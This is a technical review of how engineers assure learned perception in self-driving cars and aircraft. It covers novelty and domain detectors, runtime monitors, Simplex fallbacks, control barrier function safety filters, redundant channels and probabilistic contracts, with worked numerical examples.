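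The method by Christensen and colleagues, which builds a domain from recorded conditions, provides some of the few measured rates for flight data. They applied it to an aircraft collision avoidance system, using 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. They set the threshold to reject at most 10 percent of conditions like the recorded ones. In tests on a million artificial conditions, over 99 percent of those the method accepted were inside the known domain, which implies that it accepted at most about 2 percent of the conditions outside.

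It also rejected 41 percent of the valid conditions for the vertical system and 54 percent for the horizontal one. These rates were high partly because many of the test conditions had never occurred in the recorded flights. But even the intended rate of 10 percent would be ten times the false-alarm rate in the example above.

In another experiment, they removed one region from the vertical system's domain and tested how often the method still accepted conditions from it. Having examples from the region in advance reduced the rate from 4.2 percent to 0.55 percent. A simpler method, which accepts everything inside the smallest convex shape around the recorded data, accepted 54.7 percent.

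The National Academies committee considers domain detectors easier to evaluate than detectors of unfamiliar inputs, since independent teams can deliberately collect examples from outside the domain. But a domain detector can't detect unfamiliar inputs inside the domain, such as the pedestrian carrying a mattress.

### When unfamiliar inputs are detectable

Developers who train a detector for unfamiliar inputs have examples only of familiar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the two kinds of input may overlap, in general no method can approach the best possible error rate for every possible set of unfamiliar inputs, even as it receives more familiar examples. For example, a picture of brown water on a road could show a shallow puddle, which the training data include, or a deep flood, which they don't.

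Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection may be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Suppose each input is a single number, and the training data include 0.31 and 0.33. A new input of 0.32 could be familiar, or it could be an unfamiliar input in the gap between those two values. This ambiguity remains however much data is collected, because more data shrinks the gaps without closing them.

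Detection becomes possible if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer and fewer familiar ones as the training data grow. Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection is possible without a minimum distance if the two kinds of input don't overlap and the probability density of either kind is smooth enough.

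"Possible" here means that some finite amount of data is enough, and that amount can be enormous. If τ is about a tenth of the range of each measured value, covering every combination of four values, such as the four image properties in the runway system, takes roughly 10⁴ examples. Covering every combination of the 3,072 values in a tiny colour picture could take around 10³⁰⁷² examples.

Real images occupy only a small part of that space, so the practical prospects are better than this calculation suggests. Garov and Chaudhuri note that detectors often work reasonably well on standard tests, perhaps because real data have helpful properties. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the training data. They recommend designing different detectors for different uses rather than expecting one to work everywhere.

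### Features that the network never learned

Most detectors compare features, the internal values that a trained network computes from an image, instead of thousands of pixel values. This works only if the features reflect whatever makes the new object different. The National Academies committee calls networks "lazy" because they learn to represent only what their training task requires. A network that uses wheels to distinguish cyclists from pedestrians might represent a person in a wheelchair as an ordinary cyclist. No calculation on those features could then reveal that the training data had contained no wheelchairs.

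Finding 3-7 of the committee's report identifies the assumption that the training data varies in every important way in which unfamiliar inputs, and conditions outside the operating domain, will differ. Engineers would need to check this assumption before deployment, but they cannot.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a feature-based detector would flag dogs as unfamiliar. The detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two largely overlapped.

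Other detectors treat low confidence in the network's answer as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. But a network can have low confidence on a familiar image that shows several objects, and high confidence on a type of object missing from its training data. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, these detectors missed more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images on average while wrongly rejecting 5 percent of familiar ones. At those rates, if one image in 10,000 were unfamiliar, fewer than one alarm in 1,200 would be correct.

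Larger networks are better at separating familiar from unfamiliar examples because they learn more features. But in a hard test with the largest network, even a classifier trained on both kinds of example had an AUROC below 0.95. Li, Lu and colleagues call this error irreducible, which may be slightly too strong, because their classifier was linear and a more flexible one might separate the features better. A real monitor would probably do worse than either classifier, because it would have no unfamiliar examples to learn from.

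Developers can also train a network with an extra category for "anything else". In one experiment, the familiar categories were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples of anything else were cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice.

The committee proposes giving each learned component a novelty detector and deliberately varying its training data, for example in the height, width, colour and speed of other vehicles. Engineers would withhold some known novelties from training and use them to estimate the detector's error rate. This is sensible, but the estimate is valid only if future novelties resemble the withheld ones, which nobody can check in advance.

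The tests used to evaluate monitors can also be misleading. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one benchmark's "unfamiliar" set included a category from the training data. Correcting this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326, worse than guessing, to 0.911. The National Academies committee says the field needs research on benchmarks for detecting novelty and departures from the operating domain.

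### Unfamiliar, wrong and dangerous

An unfamiliar input doesn't always cause an error, and many errors occur on familiar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, showed this with an image classifier that was 94 percent accurate on ordinary test pictures. When they made the pictures twice as bright, accuracy fell to 80 percent. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs that counted the brighter pictures as unfamiliar would reject all of them, losing four correct answers for every error it prevented. It would also accept all the ordinary pictures that the classifier got wrong.

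They simulated such a perfect detector in 54 tests, using two network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most tests. It did worse when the images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker.

The share of errors that such a detector catches also depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur and how accurate the component is on familiar ones. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the component always gets it wrong. In a million inputs, a classifier that is 94 percent accurate on familiar inputs makes about 60,000 errors on them and 100 on unfamiliar ones, so a detector that flags every unfamiliar input catches less than 0.2 percent of the errors. A component that misses only one familiar pedestrian in 100,000 makes 10 errors on familiar inputs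 and 100 on unfamiliar ones, so the same detector catches 91 percent. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore most useful for components that are already very accurate on familiar ones.

Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers should instead judge monitors by whether they catch the component's errors. They tested a box monitor like the one in the runway system, and it caught an average of 75 percent of errors. Leaving the network's own mistakes out of the data used to build the boxes raised this to 77 percent. On average, the network had made an error on 68 percent of the images the monitor rejected. Errors were common in these tests, so that share would be much lower for a component that rarely fails.

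Error monitors are particularly weak at catching objects that a detector misses. The box monitor in the runway system examines the internal values behind each reported object, so it has nothing to examine when the network reports nothing. Failure to detect a runway is itself suspicious during a landing approach, but this clue is less useful for detecting pedestrians on a street, where a report of none is usually correct.

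Many errors are also harmless. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) estimated how much braking or steering each error would require. In two real driving datasets, between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for criticality. A monitor that raised an alarm for every error would mostly interrupt the car needlessly. But Kaul and colleagues warn that their measures can't replace tests of the whole feedback loop, in which a small error may lead to a larger one.

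### Monitors that share the component's weaknesses

A learned monitor has the same problem as the component it checks. Its detection rate is measured on test data, so the rate holds only if future inputs resemble that data, and another monitor would have to check whether they do. Christensen and colleagues left neural networks out of their domain detector because a learned detector would need an operational design domain of its own.

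A monitor that uses the same camera as the detector creates a further dependence, because the same conditions can make both fail. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a monitor fails to flag 5 percent of those misses. If the monitor's failures are unrelated to the cause of the miss, 5 pedestrians in 100,000 go undetected without an alarm. If half the detector's misses come from glare that also hides the pedestrian from the monitor, the number rises tenfold, to about 52, even though the monitor still catches 95 percent of the other misses.

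Monitors can still be useful despite this circularity. A monitor can have an easier task than the component, such as detecting fog rather than finding pedestrians in fog. Engineers can also tune it to err on the side of caution, as long as it doesn't raise too many false alarms. The last monitor in the chain can be a device that isn't learned, such as a rain gauge, whose failures engineers know how to analyse.

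### Physical consistency checks

Satellite navigation receivers have long checked their own measurements. A receiver needs signals from four satellites to calculate its position and the time, so it can use a fifth to check whether the signals are consistent. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), from Stanford University and Airbus, adapted this method to a network that locates the four corners of a runway in an image.

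The corners give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements. Software finds the position and orientation that best fit the reported corners and the runway's known dimensions, then calculates where the corners should appear. It adds up the disagreements:

T = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²

Here rᵢ is the difference between a reported and a recalculated coordinate, corrected for the fitting, and σᵢ is the uncertainty the network assigns to that coordinate. If the network's errors match its stated uncertainties, T exceeds a threshold x with probability e^(−x/2). A threshold of 9.2 therefore gives a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

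On 1,261 validation images, T closely followed this prediction. Valentin and colleagues then simulated an error of 184 m in the position of the runway's far end, and the resulting values of T were clearly separate from the normal ones. No aircraft position could make the runway look that much shorter while the near corners stayed in place. The check needs neither examples of unfamiliar images nor the correct answer. However, the test covered only one large, artificial error, and smaller ones would be harder to catch.

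The check depends partly on the network because it uses the network's uncertainty estimates. These were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20 percent. Without that correction, the false-alarm rate at the same threshold would be about 4 percent instead of 1 percent. If the estimates were instead too large in an unfamiliar scene, the check would become less sensitive when it was most needed.

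The monitor also fails when the corner errors are consistent with one another. If the network located a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners would be wrong, but they would still perfectly fit a possible aircraft position. A satellite position could reveal this mistake because it doesn't depend on the image.

Cars can use similar checks, although pedestrians have no fixed size or known location. At 50 km/h, with ten images a second, the distance to a standing pedestrian should shrink by about 1.4 m per image. If the detector reports 30 m, then 28.6 m, then 22 m, the sequence conflicts with the speed measured at the wheels. A constant error of 5 m would pass this check, just as a parallel runway passes the runway check. If the detector never reports the pedestrian, there are no distances to compare, so only another sensor, such as a radar, could reveal the pedestrian.

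## Fallback controllers, safety filters and redundant channels

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle then does something safe. Engineers therefore pair a learned component with a fallback, a simpler controller or action that takes over when something seems wrong, and make the safety claim about the pair. If the fallback always takes over early enough, the vehicle stays safe whatever the neural network does, so nobody has to prove anything about the network. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) applies this idea to contracts by letting a component run an uncertified controller as long as a certified one is ready to take over and satisfy the component's contract.

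Fighter aircraft already use such a fallback. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes this rescue and explains how similar systems could supervise neural networks. The F-16 system needs no learned perception because it relies on a stored terrain map and one fixed manoeuvre, but a car can't use a stored map to avoid pedestrians.

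### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known design of this kind, called Simplex, in the 1990s. It has an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody has verified, a safe controller simple enough to verify, and a decision module that chooses between them. In the braking example, a neural network could choose the car's speed, while the safe controller could do nothing except brake fully. Ten times a second, the car would go through these steps:

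1. The network proposes an acceleration.
2. The decision module calculates the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian a tenth of a second later.
3. It checks whether full braking from that point would still stop the car in time.
4. If so, the car carries out the network's command. If not, it brakes fully.

The check in step 3 defines the recoverable states, from which the safe controller can still prevent an accident. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car with speed v is recoverable if its distance from the pedestrian is at least 0.5v + v²/14, which is about 21 m at 50 km/h. At that speed, a car 15 m away can no longer stop in time, so the switch to the safe controller has to happen earlier. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common safety margin, based on how far the state can change in one time step. The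 car travels 1.4 m between decisions, so it should switch when it is 22 or 23 m from the pedestrian.

The safe controller only has to maintain or recover safety, not drive well, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification therefore gets no harder as the advanced controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. This is a large advantage when developers retrain a neural network.

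Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested Simplex on a real pendulum that a motor balances upright. The advanced controller was a neural network with 769 parameters, and the safe controller was a simple formula. The decision module calculated an instability index from the pendulum's angles and speeds. When the index reached 1, the safe controller took over and kept control until the index fell below 0.1. Without the gap between these thresholds, the two controllers might have alternated rapidly. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the safe controller brought it back.

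The decision module also switched if the network's output came too late. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest output took 3.976 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond limit.

Nesti and colleagues left out step 2, the calculation of the next state, because computing time was limited. They acknowledge that a single bad command could therefore push the pendulum beyond recovery before the decision module reacted. This never happened in their experiments, probably because they had estimated the recoverable region cautiously. They also varied the parameters of their pendulum model by 5 percent and found no unrecoverable state inside the region, but they note that such sampling can't rule one out.

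In the traditional design, the safe controller must be verified in advance and keeps control for good after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the network and retrain it after its mistakes. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with a check during operation that a safe plan exists, so even the fallback can be a neural network. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues used this method to prove that groups of simulated F-16s would not collide, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on predicting the aircraft's movements accurately, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise.

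### Safety filters

Simplex lets the network drive until the last safe moment, then brakes as hard as possible. A safety filter instead corrects the network's command by the smallest amount that keeps the car safe. Engineers usually build one with a control barrier function, a function h whose value is positive when the system is safe with some margin. This function is closely related to the barrier certificates they use to prove a learned controller safe, but the filter enforces the safety condition during operation.

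For the car, h can be the distance left over after full braking. Leaving out the reaction time to keep the formulas short,

h = d − v²/14

where d is the distance to the pedestrian in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. The filter allows an acceleration u only if

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. The spare distance may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. Because d shrinks by v metres per second, dh/dt = −v − v·u/7, and the condition becomes

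u ≤ 7 × (α·h/v − 1)

With α = 0.5 per second, the filter sets these limits for a car driving at 50 km/h:

| Distance to pedestrian | Spare distance h | Limit on acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 46 m | 4.6 m/s² |
| 42 m | 28 m | about 0 (no speeding up) |
| 30 m | 16 m | −2.9 m/s² (moderate braking) |
| 20 m | 6 m | −5.4 m/s² |
| 14 m | 0 m | −7 m/s² (full braking) |

If the network commands braking of 1 m/s² at 30 m, the filter increases the braking to 2.9 m/s². *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to choose the command closest to the controller's own among those that satisfy the condition.

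### Where fallbacks and filters fail

Sometimes no safe action is left. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 10 m ahead, h is about −4 m, and the condition requires braking at 8 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. Full braking would still cut the speed of impact from 50 to about 26 km/h, but the guarantee doesn't cover this case. Safety conditions can also conflict, for example if a lorry is following so closely that hard braking would cause a rear-end crash. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests that show in advance where a filter will always have a permitted command, though only for systems with linear equations of motion.

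This problem could be common in traffic. In all but one of the simulated motorway crashes that Goyal and colleagues studied, the car no longer had room to stop once the danger had begun, so a fallback that started braking only then could not have guaranteed safety. Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a safe area as a fallback.

Fallbacks and filters also rely on a model of the vehicle, and Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantees no longer hold when the real system deviates significantly from that model. On the wet road, the brakes deliver only 3.5 m/s² instead of 7 m/s². If Simplex switches at 21 m, the car hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h.

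The result for the filter depends on α. With α = 0.5 per second, the car starts slowing down so early that it never has to brake harder than about 3.5 m/s², and it avoids the pedestrian even in the wet. With α = 2, the filter does nothing until the car is 21 m away, when it already needs 28 m to stop. A low value makes the guarantee less brittle, but the car starts slowing down more than 40 m before anything in its path, including things that the network was about to steer around.

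*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter with a similar setting for how strongly it intervenes. The guarantee assumes that disturbances stay within known limits. It covers only the exact version of the filter, not the faster learned approximation that the paper also presents.

Both designs need a value for d, which is their most serious weakness when perception is learned. If the detector misses the pedestrian, neither the decision module nor the filter receives a distance, so the car drives on no matter how good the fallback controller is.

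### A verified obstacle detector beside a learned one

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses missed obstacles by giving the fallback its own way to detect them. Baidu's Apollo software drives the car using neural networks, while a conventional algorithm looks for obstacles in data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. If this algorithm finds an obstacle that the networks missed and the car could hit, the car brakes.

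The algorithm can work without machine learning because its task is much simpler. To avoid a collision, the car has to locate obstacles but not classify them as pedestrians or vans, so engineers don't have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

The lidar sends out beams at fixed angles, one above another. On flat ground, the points where neighbouring beams land are roughly level, but on an obstacle the line between them rises steeply. The algorithm treats a change in slope of more than 10 degrees as the start of an obstacle. Engineers can use trigonometry to calculate the minimum height at which an obstacle is certain to be detected at each distance. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, calls this a detectability model. For the lidar on Waymo's research cars, the minimum height was below half a metre at every distance up to 75 m.

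The resulting contract has assumptions that people can understand and often measure. The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, and a width of less than 20 cm is enough at 75 m. At least one beam must reach the ground in front of the obstacle, which excludes objects closer than about 7 m unless the car has other sensors. Every beam must also return from the first solid object it meets. Fog, rain, dust, smoke and transparent or light-absorbing surfaces can violate that assumption. The paper's rule of thumb is that the lidar's range falls tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog.

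Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that the car could have hit. An automatic comparison confirmed that the algorithm had found 7,402 of them. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and concluded that it had missed none. In 153 cases the label was larger than the real object or misplaced, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two.

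The 7,565 cases are not independent, because the same vehicles appear in successive frames. If they were, the result would imply a miss rate of at most about one in 2,500, but the actual evidence is much weaker. The geometric analysis provides most of the assurance, but it covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground, not the steps that group points and filter out noise.

The researchers then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at speeds from 5 to 40 m/s. In a third of them, they deleted the vehicle from the neural networks' output. According to their formula, the fallback should prevent every such collision at speeds up to 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). Below that speed, the fallback matched the results of braking from the start, which is the best that braking can achieve, but above it the fallback led to more collisions.

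The speed limit is somewhat too high because the formula allows only 0.01 s before the brakes act. With the half-second delay from the braking example, the limit falls to about 52 km/h, or about 38 km/h on a wet road, and both speeds are still useful for city driving.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that the networks miss and that stand still or move away, and the fallback can only brake. Once the main system has detected an obstacle, the fallback does not intervene. Bansal and colleagues cite the Tempe crash as a reason for their design, but Uber's system had detected Elaine Herzberg and failed to predict her path. If that system had kept her in its list of objects, this fallback would not have braked.

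### Bloomfield and Rushby's case for guards

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International argue that engineers should build whole systems in this way. Their paper *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) starts from the premise that nobody understands a large neural network well enough to assure it like conventional software. They conclude that engineers should place as little trust as possible in learned parts and surround those parts with layers of simpler guards, down to one that engineers can build and verify by conventional methods.

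This works well for actions. Conventional software can check whether a car's planned manoeuvre would lead to a collision, given a model of where the road, vehicles and pedestrians are. But learned perception builds that model, and the check is unreliable if the model is wrong. The system also has no independent knowledge of the world to check its perception against.

In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that perception is inherently difficult because it works backwards from an image to the objects that caused it. They would prefer a system that uses its model to predict what the sensors will record next and treats large prediction errors as a warning. For example, a vehicle that suddenly vanishes from view might be hidden behind a white lorry that the detector has missed. They expect this approach to justify only modest confidence.

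In some applications, engineers can avoid the problem. A conventional navigation system can keep a drone inside a permitted area, whatever its neural network does. A driverless bus on its own fenced track needs much less perception than one in traffic. For cars on ordinary roads, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest automatic emergency braking as the final safeguard, triggered by a simple sensor such as a radar.

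An emergency-braking guard is admittedly crude. It may brake for no reason, or brake hard when slowing down earlier would have been enough, and it may cause a rear-end collision. It also does little about other kinds of accident. One classification sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, and tests found current emergency braking ineffective against side-on collisions at junctions.

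False alarms can lead people to switch off a guard, which then gives no protection. The designers of the F-16 system ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. During its development, a pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend a middle layer between the main system and the emergency brake. In their example, the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect only an obstruction and stop the car abruptly. A middle layer with its own, simpler perception could change lanes earlier as a precaution. This layer may use machine learning because it doesn't have to ensure safety. It only has to make emergency braking rare enough for people to accept. Nuclear power stations similarly use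 a system that limits the reactor's operation to reduce the need for emergency shutdowns.

Several research groups take the opposing view that engineers can assure the learned parts themselves. They set requirements for perception, analyse the hazards, and choose training and test data to cover them. The National Academies committee's accuracy targets for each scenario fit this view. The best argument for it is that simple guards can't perform many of the tasks that safety depends on. Lidar can detect an object in the road, but not a police officer's order to stop or a school bus's flashing red lights. In the Waymo incidents described earlier, the cars needed better perception or judgement, and an emergency brake would have prevented few of the violations.

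Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of this argument. They describe a spectrum between the two views, and in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) they concede that a guard may itself need AI because perception is so difficult without it. The remaining disagreement is about how much a safety argument should rely on a neural network's measured performance. A verified guard can support most of a claim about avoiding large stationary objects, so engineers have little reason to rely on the network for that task. They currently have no alternative to learned perception when the system must obey a police officer.

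### Redundant channels and shared failures

If no single channel is reliable enough, engineers can use two and arrange the system so that an accident requires both to fail. Two channels that each fail once in 10,000 demands (10⁻⁴) fail together once in 100 million (10⁻⁸) if their failures are independent. If a share β of each channel's failures has a cause that also disables the other, then

P(both fail) ≈ β × 10⁻⁴ + ((1 − β) × 10⁻⁴)²

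| Share of failures in common | Probability that both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ |
| All | 10⁻⁴ |

If the two channels share 1 percent of their failures, the pair fails a hundred times as often as it would if the failures were independent. A third channel with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared causes would disable it too.

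Channels can share failures even if their developers never communicate. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed that this can happen simply because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose neither channel ever fails in 99 percent of situations, while in the other 1 percent each fails once in 100 times. Each channel then has an overall failure probability of 10⁻⁴. Even if the two fail independently within the hard situations, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times the 10⁻⁸ expected if their failures were independent across all situations.

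In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written versions of a conventional program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. At least two versions failed on 1,255 of the cases, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and in two cases eight versions failed together. Redundancy still helped, since a majority vote among three versions failed, on average, less than a tenth as often as a single version.

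Neural networks show the same pattern. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues collected 7,500 unaltered photographs that the network ResNet-50 had misclassified. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, labelled only about 2 percent of them correctly, though it would have labelled most correctly if the two networks' errors had been independent. The researchers had looked for difficult pictures, so this figure doesn't measure how many errors the networks share in ordinary use. But it does show that giving two networks different designs is not enough to make their errors independent when both learn from the same training images.

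Different sensors should help more, because a scene that is hard for one may be easy for another. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's analysis to such cases and showed that two channels can do better than they would if their failures were independent. Darkness can hide a pedestrian from a camera but does not affect radar. Fog, however, affects both cameras and lidars.

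The system also has to combine the sensors' results correctly. In Tempe, Uber's system kept reclassifying Herzberg partly because it prioritized first one sensor and then another. Bloomfield and Rushby note that better methods of combining sensors now exist, but nobody knows how to assure them.

They accept that diverse channels are generally more reliable than single ones, but see no feasible way to validate that failures are independent. The amount of testing required supports their view. To show with 95 percent confidence that two channels share less than 1 percent of their failures, engineers would have to observe about 300 failures of one channel without the other failing too. At one failure per 10,000 demands, that takes about 3 million demands. The claimed probability of roughly 10⁻⁸ that both channels fail on the same demand requires them to share less than 0.01 percent of their failures,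 and showing that takes about 300 million demands.

### A channel that may be perfect

In 2012, Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Their method pairs a complex channel A with a channel B that is simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no fault that could ever make it fail. If A fails on a demand with probability p_A, and B has such a fault with probability p_B, then

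P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The multiplication is valid because whether B contains a fault doesn't depend on which demand comes next. The bound covers the worst case, in which a faulty B fails whenever A does. If testing shows that a learned driving system (A) fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99.9 percent sure that the guard (B) has no fault, the bound is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about 30 million demands without a failure.

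Engineers can use this result only if B is simple enough for reviews and proofs to justify high confidence that it is perfect, which rules out a second pedestrian detector based on a neural network. B must also be able to prevent the accident by itself, and engineers must account separately for the harm it causes by acting unnecessarily.

The two probabilities are themselves estimates, and a single mistake could make both wrong. For example, both teams may have worked from the same incorrect description of the road. Littlewood and Rushby propose a cautious allowance for this. If C is the probability of such a shared mistake, and the engineers assume that both channels would then fail, the bound becomes

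C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

If C is one in 100,000, the bound rises from 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻⁵, and further improvements to either channel hardly change it.

The lidar algorithm in *Perception Simplex* is a promising candidate for channel B, but it doesn't yet meet these conditions. Its analysis would have to cover the complete algorithm, and the algorithm would be "perfect" only while the lidar beams return as assumed. If fog thick enough to defeat both the lidar and the cameras occurred in one demand out of 10,000, both channels could fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per demand, even if the algorithm contained no fault. The car would have to recognise the fog and slow down before it needed either channel.

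## Revised contracts, safety cases and standards

Monitors, fallbacks and redundant channels protect a system when a contract no longer applies, but they leave the contract unchanged. Some researchers have rewritten contracts to express uncertainty. Others treat contracts as one kind of evidence within a broader argument called a safety case, as most regulators now do.

### Resilience contracts

Michael Sievers and Azad Madni, of the University of Southern California, have developed resilience contracts since 2014. Their starting point is that an ordinary contract consists of fixed assertions that must hold at all times. For example, a contract might require a drone to continue its mission as long as its battery voltage stays above a threshold. Engineers can prove properties of such a rule, but it gives no guidance if the drone can't determine its battery's condition or if something happens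 that the designers left out.

Madni, Erwin and Sievers (2020), in *Constructing Models for Systems Resilience*, replace the assumption with a belief and the guarantee with a reward. The belief is a probability for each state the system might be in, and the reward is a score for taking a given action in a given state. Together they form a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for making decisions when some of the facts are hidden. After taking action a and making observation o, the system updates its belief b:

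b′(s′) = p(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s) / p(o | a, b)

Here T is the probability that the action leads from state s to state s′, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The system then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, giving later rewards less weight than immediate ones.

In the wet-road example, suppose the car starts with a 2 percent belief that the road is wet. A sensor then reports wheel slip, which it does 60 percent of the time on wet roads and 5 percent of the time on dry ones. The belief in a wet road rises to

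0.02 × 0.6 / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 20%

Suppose also that staying at 50 km/h earns 1 point on a dry road and loses 20 on a wet one, while slowing to 44 km/h earns nothing either way. The report lowers the expected reward of staying at 50 km/h from about 0.6 to about −3, so the car slows down even though the road is probably dry. An ordinary contract can't express this kind of caution, because its assumption is either true or false.

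Flexible assertions can also change during use. Designers begin with the states they know and the faults they expect, then add hidden states with very low probabilities. During operation, the system compares the model's predictions with what happens and adjusts the probabilities. If an observation fits none of the states, the system adds a new state.

This flexibility weakens what engineers can prove. They can still analyse the model at any moment and calculate, for example, the probability that the drone will fail from its current state. But the result applies only to that version of the model, and the next update may change it. A new state also has no reward assigned to it. If a car created a state for "brown water across the road", somebody would still have to specify that driving into the water is dangerous.

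With learned perception, the belief can also become far too confident, because the update treats successive observations as independent once the state is known. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 percent of images, ten images in a row with no detection reduce the odds that someone is there by a factor of about ten billion. If the misses are caused by glare that lasts through all ten images, the images justify a reduction by a factor of only ten. Designers can correct this by including glare in the state, but only if they anticipate it.

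The sample contracts in the 2020 paper are also less cautious than the mathematics would allow, because each rule acts on the most probable state. For instance, the drone flies towards its target if it is most probably healthy, most probably has enough battery and most probably has not arrived yet. A car following this kind of rule would treat a road as dry and stay at 50 km/h even if there were a 20 percent chance that the road was wet.

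Resilience contracts have had little testing. *Extending Formal Modeling for Resilient Systems Design* (Madni, Sievers and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the approach on simulated and real quadcopters and reported that the model could perform simple actions with incomplete knowledge. It left the feature meant to deal with surprises, learning previously unseen states, for future work. The drone mission in the 2020 paper is hypothetical and has no measurements. In 2025, SEBoK still described resilience modelling as an emerging topic with no single accepted method.

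### Stochastic contracts

Stochastic contracts keep the assumption and the guarantee but attach a probability to each. If the assumption holds with probability at least q, and the guarantee holds with probability at least p whenever the assumption does, then

P(G) ≥ p × q

Suppose 95 percent of a car's stops are on dry roads, and the brakes deliver 7 m/s² in 99.99 percent of those. The contract then covers about 95 percent of all stops, whereas an ordinary contract would give no figure for stops overall.

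Such contracts can still be combined, using a theory that Benoît Delahaye, Benoît Caillaud and Axel Legay published in 2011. As in *ScenicProver*, the combined failure probability is at most the sum of the components' failure probabilities. If the detector in the braking example fails once in 100,000 demands, and the controller and brakes each fail once in 10 million, the whole chain fails at most 1.02 times in 100,000. Engineers can therefore set a failure limit for the car and divide it among the suppliers.

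These contracts give up any assurance about a particular trip. The 5 percent of stops on wet roads are clustered, because on a rainy day every stop is one of them. The contracts also still depend on an assumption about the environment. They replace "the road is dry" with "roads are dry as often as our records suggest", which is more realistic but harder for a car to check while driving.

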